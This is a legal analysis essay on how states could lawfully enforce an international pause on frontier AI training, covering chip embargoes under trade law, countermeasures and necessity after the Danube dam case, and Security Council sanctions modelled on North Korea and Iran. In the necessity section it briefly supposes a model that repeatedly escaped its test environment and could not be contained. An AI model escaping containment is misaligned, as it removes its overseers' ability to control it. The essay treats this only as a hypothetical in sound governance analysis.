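The scientists identified the region without entering China, because CFC-11 drifts across borders and has a distinctive chemical signature. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a banned model or running approved ones, so inspectors would have to examine what its chips were doing. Even with the evidence in the atmosphere, the increase in CFC-11 emissions took about six years to discover.

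### Refusing to sell chips

Scher and colleagues would use sanctions and visa bans to reinforce the MIRI draft's ban on chip sales to non-parties. In general, a state may refuse to sell its goods to another unless it has agreed otherwise in a treaty. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1986 to a US trade embargo on Nicaragua. The court held that the embargo did not break the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs but did break a friendship treaty between the two countries.

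For most states, the relevant trade treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. The GATT binds governments, so ASML could decline an Indian order for its machines without needing a defence under it, but a government that forbade the sale would need one. Article XI prohibits most bans on imports and exports, and Article I requires a government to treat all WTO members alike, so allowing sales to parties to the AI treaty while forbidding them to India would raise a problem under both. If the non-party were France, the Netherlands would also have to justify the ban under EU law, which normally forbids export restrictions between member states.

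By 1997 no government had brought a WTO case against the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. The OECD thought this was partly because a complainant would have been challenging an agreement that most of the world had signed. A pause treaty with 150 parties might be similarly protected, but one between the two superpowers and a few allies would not. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, China soon filed a WTO complaint, although the case does not appear to have reached a panel.

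### The health defence

If India did complain about a ban on chip sales, the parties could invoke Article XX of the GATT, which excuses measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". But the article's opening words bar governments from applying such measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

In the leading case, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their trawlers use devices to let sea turtles escape. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, accepted that conserving turtles was a legitimate aim under a separate part of Article XX. It still ruled against the United States because the country had negotiated seriously with states in the Americas but not with the complainants, and had insisted on essentially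 its own rules regardless of local conditions. The United States then offered talks and agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well. Malaysia challenged the ban again in 2001 and lost.

India's lawyers would therefore ask whether the parties had tried in good faith to bring India in, and whether they would lift the ban if India adopted equivalent limits on its own. A pause treaty would be much easier to defend if it had a clause like paragraph 8 of the ozone treaty. The parties would also have to show that no milder measure would work. India could reply that they should sell it inference-only chips, or ordinary chips under monitoring, and a total ban might fail for that reason.

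The defence could succeed despite the dispute over how dangerous AI is. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos and said that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. However, the link between asbestos and cancer was well established, and nobody knows how far a panel would extend the Appellate Body's reasoning to a catastrophe that has never happened.

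### The security defence

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". It also allows measures that carry out UN Charter obligations for peace and security, such as a mandatory Security Council embargo.

For decades governments argued over whether a state could simply declare that the exception applied. A panel ruled on the question in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Central Asia. The panel ruled for Russia, but it decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that one did, given the conflict between the two countries since 2014. It let Russia define its own security interests in good faith, and required only a plausible connection between those interests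 and the restrictions.

Later panels have been less willing to accept security arguments. In 2020 a panel accepted some of the measures Saudi Arabia took against a Qatari broadcaster after the two countries broke off relations, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating its broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China", because they did not consider the situations behind these measures serious enough to be emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that each state is the sole judge of its own security.

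An ordinary refusal to join a pause treaty would probably not qualify as an emergency in international relations either, if relations were otherwise good. The parties would have a better argument if India openly announced a race to superintelligence and relations collapsed. Even in peacetime, Article XXI covers trade in goods that supply a military establishment, which would help the parties if the Indian army were the customer. If both defences failed, the parties could justify the ban as a countermeasure only if India had broken international law.

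### A court without judges

The WTO can still hear a complaint, but a losing government can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has not heard an appeal since 2019 (Pahis 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). The United States objects that the body's judges exceeded their powers, and it has blocked new appointments until no members remain. In February 2026 it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seats (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By June the count had reached 98 (Moroses 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*).

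A government that loses before a panel can appeal to this empty court and leave the case unresolved. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes how the United States did this after a panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that some of its clean-energy tax credits broke trade rules. Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* notes that neither the United States nor India has joined them.

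India could therefore win its case against an American chip ban and get only a published opinion. The WTO would not authorize India to retaliate while the appeal was pending, although India might retaliate anyway. This makes trade law a weak obstacle to a determined coalition. But it also means that the parties would judge for themselves whether their embargo was lawful, which would hurt its legitimacy in the countries they most need to persuade. A pause treaty could offer non-parties independent arbitration over chip sales, and a coalition confident of its evidence would have little reason to refuse.

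### The value of staying out

The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve in some respects. Barrett points out that ozone depletion harmed every country and that replacing the chemicals that caused it cost relatively little. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty created new markets for them.

Chipmakers might gain in a similar way from a switch to inference-only chips. But these chips would be a substitute only for the permitted uses of AI. A government that wants a more capable model than anyone else has, for its army or its economy, would not accept an approved model instead. The benefit of staying outside the Montreal Protocol shrank as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer customers for their CFCs. An AI treaty could have the opposite effect, because each country that joined would leave outsiders with one fewer competitor.

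That would also make it hard to agree on compensation. The ozone fund could estimate what it cost a factory to change its coolant, but no committee could price an AI model that a country never built. Governments that believed the model would kill everyone would ask for nothing, while those that expected it to make them rich or powerful might ask for more than anyone could pay.

The parties to a treaty pausing AI would control a scarcer product than CFCs. Korea could learn to make its own CFCs within a few years, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips without foreign machines. A chip embargo would therefore do far more damage to a laboratory in India or France than the loss of imported CFCs could have done to Korea. But it would take effect slowly, because the laboratory could keep using the chips it already had and smugglers could bring in more. It would also encourage the excluded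 country to develop its own chip industry.

The parties could add pressure by closing their markets to a non-party's other exports, the kind of threat that worried Korea. Barrett warns that such blunt restrictions become less believable the more severe they are, and that using them to enforce an unfair agreement could start a trade war. Malaysia or the Netherlands might well give in, but the United States or China could absorb the losses for years, and one of those two would probably have the most advanced AI.

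## The Danube dam judgment: countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A coalition that refuses to sell chips to an outsider usually breaks no legal obligation, except perhaps under trade law. It may well break international law if it freezes that state's foreign reserves, cancels agreed deliveries, or interferes with computers in a foreign data centre. The two main excuses for such acts are countermeasures and necessity. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act taken to make a lawbreaking state comply again. Necessity excuses a state that had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The leading judgment on both is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which two governments had each broken a treaty and claimed an excuse.

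### A river and two dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build linked power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, one at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and one at Nagymaros in Hungary. They would split the costs and the electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would send water down a canal to the turbines at Gabčíkovo, and another at Nagymaros would even out the surges downstream.

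By spring 1989 the Gabčíkovo dam was 85% complete, while work on the Nagymaros dam had barely begun. Many Hungarians had turned against the project because they feared it would ruin wetlands and groundwater and reduce the yield of the wells that gave Budapest two thirds of its water. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros that May and abandoned it in October. Hungary also never finished its part of the works at Dunakiliti.

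That left Czechoslovakia with a nearly finished power station and no water for it. After two years of fruitless talks, it began building a substitute dam upstream, where both banks were Czechoslovak. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. In October, Czechoslovakia closed the river at the new dam and sent 80 to 90% of the flow into its own canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and agreed with Hungary to let the court decide it.

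### Why Hungary lost

Hungary argued that ecological necessity excused it for stopping work. The judges readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but said that a state must establish that a peril exists and that fearing one is not enough. Hungary's Academy of Sciences had reported that it did not know enough about the risks. A committee of the academy thought a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. Most of the feared damage would also have come slowly.

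Hungary had other ways to protect itself, such as tipping gravel into the river to replace what the dam held back, or purifying river water for Budapest. These would have cost more, but a state cannot plead necessity merely because the lawful option is expensive. Hungary had also helped create the situation, since it had asked for the works to be sped up three months before it suspended them.

The court never decided whose scientists were right about the dams. A party that broke a pause treaty might therefore lose without any ruling on how dangerous AI is. Suppose Japan resumed training because it suspected a rival of running a secret project. To plead necessity, Japan would have to prove that the project existed and gravely threatened it, and that inspections or diplomacy could not have dealt with the threat. The law also allows the treaty's drafters to exclude the plea.

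The Court also rejected Hungary's termination of the treaty. Necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but it does not end the treaty, and the state must perform it again once the emergency is over. Hungary also relied on Czechoslovakia's breach, but it gave notice in May 1992, before Czechoslovakia had diverted any water. Hungary's claim that circumstances had changed fundamentally failed too. The end of communism was not closely enough connected to the treaty's purpose, and the treaty's clauses on water quality and nature showed that new environmental knowledge was not wholly unforeseen. A court would probably give a similar answer to a government that left a pause because it believed researchers had made superintelligence safe, particularly if the treaty had a procedure for raising the limit.

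### Why Czechoslovakia lost too

Slovakia argued, as a fallback, that the diversion was a countermeasure. Hungary had broken the treaty first, and Czechoslovakia had asked it many times to resume work. But the court considered the diversion disproportionate to the injury, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint project whose benefits it would share.

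The judges did not object to Czechoslovakia building the substitute dam, because it could have abandoned the project at any time before closing the river. By the same reasoning, a state that filled a data centre with chips would not yet have broken a treaty that banned only training above a threshold. Other states could not take countermeasures until a training run began, which might leave them only months to stop it. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem because it also bans large chip clusters outside monitored facilities.

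The treaty remained in force even though both sides had broken it. According to the court's press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), each had to compensate the other, and they had to run the substitute dam jointly unless they agreed otherwise. They never agreed on how to carry out the judgment. Slovakia asked for a further ruling in 1998 and withdrew the request in 2017.

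### The conditions for a countermeasure

The International Law Commission set out the rules more fully in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Articles 49 to 53 impose these conditions on countermeasures:

- The target must be a state that has broken an international obligation, and the aim must be to make it comply, not to punish it.
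- The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
- The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach.
- It must be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the wrongdoer complies.
- It may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights, peremptory norms or the inviolability of diplomats.

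A state that takes countermeasures also acts at its own risk, because if it is wrong about the original breach, it has no excuse for its own breach.

Article 49 gives this right only to an "injured" state. Article 48 lets other states invoke an obligation owed to all, but Article 54 leaves open whether they may also take countermeasures. It says only that the articles do not affect their right to take "lawful measures". The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001) called the practice of such countermeasures embryonic, but there has been more since. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU, the United States and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although Russia had attacked none of them. Some lawyers see this as evidence that uninjured states may take countermeasures, while others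 think the practice is too selective to establish a rule.

A pause treaty might largely avoid this dispute. Article 42 also counts a state as injured if the breach of a shared obligation radically changes the position of every other state bound by it. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, since each party gives up its weapons only because the others do. Parties to a pause treaty would likewise hold back only because the others do, so Malawi could argue that an unlawful training run anywhere injured it directly. Negotiators could remove any doubt by writing this into the treaty.

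### A party exceeds the threshold

Suppose Britain joins a pause treaty modelled on the MIRI draft, then lets a company in London begin a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Britain has broken its duty to prevent such runs. The other parties ask Britain to stop the run, and it refuses. They consider three responses.

| Response | Duty it might break | Could the parties reverse it? | Main legal difficulty |
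|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze British state assets | Immunity of state property | Yes, if they keep the assets intact | Proportionality |
| Suspend chip deliveries | Supply promises and trade law | Mostly | The WTO's own disputes procedure |
| Interrupt the run by a cyber operation | Respect for sovereignty, or non-intervention | Only if it does no lasting damage | Notice, and harm to other users |

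A freeze on Britain's reserves is the easiest countermeasure to reverse. Confiscating the money would be much harder to defend, because Britain could not get it back by complying. The breach is grave enough to justify a large freeze, but not one that stops Britain from paying for imported medicines.

Freezing the company's own property is riskier. Countermeasures may hurt private firms incidentally, but they cannot override rights that a treaty gives to investors themselves. Mexico defended its tax on drinks sweetened with corn syrup as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2008, an arbitral tribunal hearing an American producer's claim rejected that defence, holding that the North American trade agreement gave investors rights of their own. The parties to a pause treaty could prevent such claims by agreeing that investment treaties do not protect prohibited AI development.

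Suspending chip deliveries has the closest connection to the breach, which helps to show that it is proportionate. In 1978 France stopped an American airline from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris. The United States threatened to suspend French flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators accepted the threat as proportionate even though it might have cost France more. But the WTO has its own procedure for authorising retaliation, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may suspend WTO obligations to answer a breach of some other treaty. The more serious objection is probably the practical one that the company in London already has the chips it needs.

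A cyber operation could stop the run at once. If the company could restart its computers later, the operation might meet the requirement that countermeasures be reversible. Destroying the model or the chips would not, and physical destruction could amount to a use of force. If the same data centre ran hospital systems, even a temporary interruption might violate human rights. And if the operation disrupted servers in Ireland, the legal excuse for acting against Britain would not cover Ireland, which had done nothing wrong.

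Giving notice would allow the company to defend itself, so the parties would have to argue that the case was too urgent for notice. Britain would find it hard to object, because its attorney general said in 2018 that a state need not always give warning before a countermeasure against a cyber attack. A remote switch of the kind the MIRI draft allows would be legally simpler, because Britain would have consented to it when joining the treaty and the parties would not need a legal excuse to use it.

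If Britain stopped the run, the parties could keep proportionate measures in place until it had also dealt with the consequences, for example by handing over or deleting a partly trained model. The parties would then have to lift the measures.

### Suspending the pause itself

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention gives injured parties another remedy if there is a "material breach", such as violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. An unlawful frontier training run would almost certainly qualify. The other parties could unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for Britain alone or for everyone. A single party could suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changed every party's position.

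This remedy suits a treaty whose benefits are easy to withhold. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that their treaty on intermediate-range forces prohibited, suspended its own obligations and withdrew six months later. This freed the United States from limits it believed Russia was ignoring, but Russia kept the missile and the treaty no longer limited either country.

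With AI the result could be worse. If China answered Britain's breach by resuming frontier training, there would be two dangerous projects, and the United States would have a reason to start a third. The threat might still deter a government that valued the pause mainly because it held back China. But carrying out the threat would harm everyone, including states that had complied.

Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules for responding to a breach. A pause treaty could forbid parties to suspend the limits on training but let them deny the violator treaty benefits such as chip sales, funds and access to shared computing. The parties might insist on an exception, because a superpower is unlikely to promise to keep pausing while its rival moves ahead.

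### A non-party that has broken no rule

Suppose that France never joined and a French laboratory begins the same run. The coalition can take countermeasures only if it can show that France has broken some other obligation, such as the no-harm rule. Its members could still plead necessity or turn to retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful acts. For example, they could expel French diplomats, refuse visas to the laboratory's staff, cut research ties, or stop selling chips where trade law allowed it.

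A freeze on French reserves could no longer be excused as a countermeasure, because there would be no prior breach to answer. The coalition could justify a cyber operation only if the operation broke no rule or if necessity excused it. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, examine the first possibility in the Lieber Institute post *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. The post is based on their chapter about sabotaging a rival's AI programme and uses China as the example. They consider Chinese AI development very unlikely to count as an armed attack or, in most cases, an unlawful intervention against the United States. The United States therefore could not normally justify sabotage as self-defence or a countermeasure.

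They still think some sabotage might be lawful, though they stress that they are not recommending it. In their view, corrupting an AI developer's data would probably not be a use of force, and no rule bans cyber sabotage as such. The main restriction is the ban on intervention, which covers coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen look at what the attacker is trying to achieve. An operation that only slowed China's progress might escape the ban, but one meant to dictate what China does might not.

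Their distinction is awkward for a coalition enforcing a pause, because its whole purpose would be to make France stop. Announcing that the disruption would continue until France changed its policy would look like textbook coercion. A secret operation would look less coercive, but it would also do less to persuade France to join, and outsiders could not check whether it was justified.

Many governments would also deny that an operation is lawful whenever it involves neither force nor coercion. France holds that a cyber operation can violate its sovereignty by penetrating its systems or producing effects on its territory. Britain denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule of this kind. As long as states disagree, a coalition could make a respectable legal argument for a carefully limited operation, but France, if it were the target, could make an equally respectable argument that the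 operation was unlawful. It could then take countermeasures of its own.

### Can a small risk of extinction be "grave and imminent"?

The coalition could plead necessity even if France had done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, it would have to show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the act did not seriously harm an essential interest of France or of the international community. According to the Commission's commentary, the protected interest may belong to the international community as a whole, so human survival would clearly count.

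The law allows the plea only narrowly because governments have abused it. Germany invoked necessity when it invaded Belgium in 1914. Britain had a stronger case for necessity in 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began to pollute the coast of Cornwall. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, but the oil was already in the sea and nobody doubted the danger.

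Extinction is as grave as a peril can be, but it is difficult to show that it is imminent. The Danube judges said imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'", though they allowed that a distant peril could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. MIRI's prediction of extinction might meet that test if a court accepted it as established, but a 5% chance of extinction would not.

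But a low probability should not automatically rule out the plea. If engineers agreed that a reactor near the border had a one in twenty chance of exploding that night, it would be absurd to deny the peril because the reactor would probably not explode. The Commission's commentary allows for this, since it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the available evidence clearly establishes the danger. With AI, the experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all, so the coalition's position is closer to Hungary's than to that of the reactor's neighbours.

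On the evidence available in late 2026, a court would therefore probably reject a plea of necessity directed at frontier training in general. A plea about one particular model could be stronger. For example, independent evaluators might find that the model had repeatedly escaped its test environment and agree that its planned successor could not be contained. If the developer were about to start training that successor, the danger would be specific and close.

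Critics could fairly object that this standard makes states wait too long. Hungary could have watched the river for five years and then changed course, but nobody could change course after human extinction. It would make sense to ask whether the last chance to prevent a catastrophe is near, even if the catastrophe is not. However, no international court has clearly adopted that test for necessity, and it would appeal to any government that wanted to sabotage a competitor.

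The coalition would also have to show that talks, embargoes and the Security Council could not stop the run in time. A state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot plead necessity, and France would point out that American companies led the race to build these models and sold the chips used to train them. This rule would not bar Malawi from making the plea, but Malawi could not carry out the operation.

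## North Korea and Iran before the Security Council: sanctions, withdrawal and the veto

If a coalition can prove neither a prior breach nor an imminent peril, its only lawful way to coerce a state outside its treaty is to persuade the UN Security Council to act. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council could bind a member such as India even if it never joins a pause treaty.

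The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade bans and asset freezes. If it considers those inadequate, it can authorise force under Article 42. Each decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Security Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, although it ordered no sanctions. It could probably also apply it to an attempt to build superintelligence without showing that a catastrophe was imminent, which a state pleading necessity must show. In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that the Council has wide discretion but is legally bound by the Charter's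 purposes and principles.

### General rules for every state

The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, but in April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which used Chapter VII to impose permanent duties on all states. They must ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must guard sensitive materials and control exports. A few months earlier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The main treaties dealt with governments and barely covered private smugglers.

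India objected that the Council was legislating, which it saw as a task for states negotiating a treaty. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, argued that fifteen states could not make law for the rest, especially when five of them had nuclear weapons. It eventually voted in favour. The resolution's defenders could reply that every UN member had accepted Article 25, that the gap was urgent and that a treaty would have taken years. But states can often leave a treaty, whereas a Council resolution with no end date lasts until the Council repeals it, and any permanent member can veto the repeal.

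A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license large training runs and forbid companies to exceed a threshold. This model suits AI fairly well because private companies do most frontier training, but it would not cover government laboratories unless the Council added a duty that Resolution 1540 lacks. A binding duty also does not guarantee prompt compliance. Many states took years to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, and the Council has not punished them for the delay.

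### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and, on 12 March 1993, gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and what it called the IAEA's bias as its reasons. In May the Council asked it to reconsider but did not order it to do so.

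On 11 June, one day before the notice expired, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal after talks with the United States. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium programme. When that deal collapsed, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day, because only one day of the old notice remained.

The NPT has no procedure for suspending a notice of withdrawal. Many governments thought North Korea had to give a new three months' notice and a new explanation. Even on that view, its withdrawal could have taken effect in April 2003, unless its inadequate reasons or existing breaches made the notice invalid. The other parties never settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. At a treaty meeting that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the parties did not have to decide whether to display it.

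The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons and in nuclear and missile technology, stopped sales of luxury goods and froze assets. The resolution also ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and meet the NPT's obligations for its parties.

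That order made the argument about withdrawal much less important, because the Council had used the Charter to impose the treaty's main duties on North Korea whether or not it had left. If it was still a party, it was bound by the treaty as well.

### Leaving under Article XV of the MIRI draft

Under Article XV of the November 2025 draft, a state that has withdrawn remains subject to protective action if credible evidence shows that it is trying to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea, as a precedent. But the authority for those sanctions came from the Security Council, not from the NPT, which North Korea had abandoned. If the remaining NPT parties had voted on their own to keep North Korea under the treaty's rules, their vote would not have bound it.

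The resolution is also a poor precedent for the protective action the draft allows. The Council limited itself to measures under Article 41, which excludes force. Protective action can include force, and Article XII of the draft lets a single party begin it before anyone else has judged its evidence. The party should normally appeal to the Security Council first, among other steps, but it can skip that appeal in an emergency.

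Article XV could have a more modest legal effect. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty releases its parties from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise. Negotiators could therefore include a term under which a former party still accepts certain non-forcible measures, such as remote shutdown of chips it bought while a member.

The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year the departing state would remain bound, so it could not lawfully start a prohibited training run, and the other states would have time to negotiate or prepare sanctions. The draft copies the NPT's "extraordinary events" test almost word for word, and again lets the departing state judge whether it has met the test. But the state has to notify only the technical body and does not have to give reasons. Sending a notice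 with reasons to the Security Council as well would have no drawback and would give the Council a natural occasion to act.

The draft also lacks a rule on suspending a notice of withdrawal, the same gap that North Korea exploited. A government could give notice, suspend it after eleven months, and then spend years threatening to leave within weeks. One added sentence would fix this by requiring a state that suspends or withdraws its notice to start again with a full year's notice.

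The most unusual duty is to give up or disable large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving the treaty. The Executive Council must approve any destination for the hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this duty goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in older treaties. The nearest equivalent is a milder measure from 2009, when the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve a right to take back what they had supplied if the buyer left the IAEA's inspection system.

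A government that leaves because it wants to train a frontier model has the strongest reason to keep its chips and will probably refuse to give them up. A government that leaves over cost or inspections would lose chips it uses for hospitals or weather forecasting. A duty to give up chips before leaving would therefore place the greatest burden on the countries that pose the least danger. It might still be worth having, because a state that refused would break the agreement while it was still a party. The other parties could then take countermeasures months before the withdrawal took effect, which they could not do if the state could lawfully leave with its chips.

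The duty would be weakest against a superpower. If the United States gave notice, it would remain on the Executive Council for another year and could block approval of any destination for its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. This would make withdrawal much less attractive, but it would also let each government destroy a large part of the other's economy in an unrelated crisis, and a hacker who got control of the switches could do the same. I expect both militaries would resist the idea.

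### Iran and the reversed veto

Iran never left the NPT. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. It first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions when Iran did not. In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection. In return, Resolution 2231 ended the UN sanctions.

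Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council would have 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions would return automatically, so a veto could only help to restore them.

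The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use this "snapback" in 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed or gave no support, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

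Russia and China say the UN sanctions on Iran never came back into force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, they mainly argue that the American withdrawal caused the crisis and that the three European governments lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. In 2023, for example, the Europeans kept some missile-related sanctions that the deal had scheduled to end. Russia and China also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that this took the matter off the Council's agenda.

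Britain and its allies answer that Iran committed the first breaches and that they themselves followed the procedure. In *Security Council divisions deepen over 1737 Committee and the snapback dispute*, Basu Sharma (2026) describes the failed vote as central to their case because it lets them argue that the Council itself restored the sanctions.

The resolution's text seems to favour the Europeans. It required only that a participant believe there had been significant non-performance, and the 30 days ended three weeks before the expiry date. But under a respectable general principle, a state cannot claim the benefit of an agreement it has disowned, and the resolution did not exclude that principle. No court has ruled on the dispute.

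States now disagree about whether the old resolutions apply. The EU reimposed its sanctions within days, and the UN Secretariat treats the resolutions as back in force, but Russia and China do not. Both sides sit on the committee meant to supervise the sanctions, which had no chairman by September 2026. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had also rejected all eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate. Russia had ended the equivalent panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024.

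Western members can still get Iran discussed because votes on the agenda are procedural and cannot be vetoed. In March 2026, two weeks into the American war on Iran, they won such a vote by 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Reuters, 2026). They won another by the same margin in October, when the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran had still not let his inspectors verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could work only at the Bushehr power station, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026). They had left the country in June 2025 because of military attacks, so the lack of access cannot be blamed entirely on the sanctions, though the sanctions have not ended it either.

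After the September veto, Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions remain "binding on every Member State" (Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). She is probably right about the law, but the snapback bypassed the veto only in restoring the sanctions. Appointing a chairman, choosing experts and renewing their mandate still needed Russian and Chinese agreement.

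### AI on the Council's agenda

The Council has discussed AI several times since July 2023, when Britain held the first formal meeting on it, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 France convened the first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains.

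Some invited speakers went further. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Council members they faced "an unprecedented threat" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Dario Amodei said that misuse and loss of control were grave enough to concern the Council (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). He proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Council could base such a ban on Resolution 1540, which already obliges states to keep these weapons from private groups.

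But these were the views of guests, and the Council itself has not found under Article 39 that AI development threatens the peace. At the September meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). China's ambassador called for more cooperation and regulation but attacked major powers' attempts to keep a technological monopoly, so he would probably not welcome an embargo that American officials had designed.

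An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Six days later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that it had "a special duty" to stop technological competition from destabilising international peace. Latvia, which held the Council's presidency that month, had already said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and would leave that to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*).

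Even if the politics changed, the veto would protect the most likely violators. The United States and China have the leading laboratories, and Britain and France have significant ones. If France refused to join a pause, it could veto sanctions against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions under Chapter VII. Council enforcement would therefore be strongest against countries further from superintelligence, such as India, Japan or Brazil, unless a permanent member chose to shield them, as Russia and China shield Iran.

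### A snapback for a pause treaty

A treaty cannot order the Security Council to impose sanctions, so the Council would have to adopt a separate resolution when the pause began, without a veto from any permanent member. That resolution would include the sanctions but suspend them. Iran's case suggests which questions the resolution should settle in advance.

| Question | Iran | A possible rule for AI |
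|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | A participant, with later disputes over states that had left or broken the deal | Any current party, even if others accuse it of a breach |
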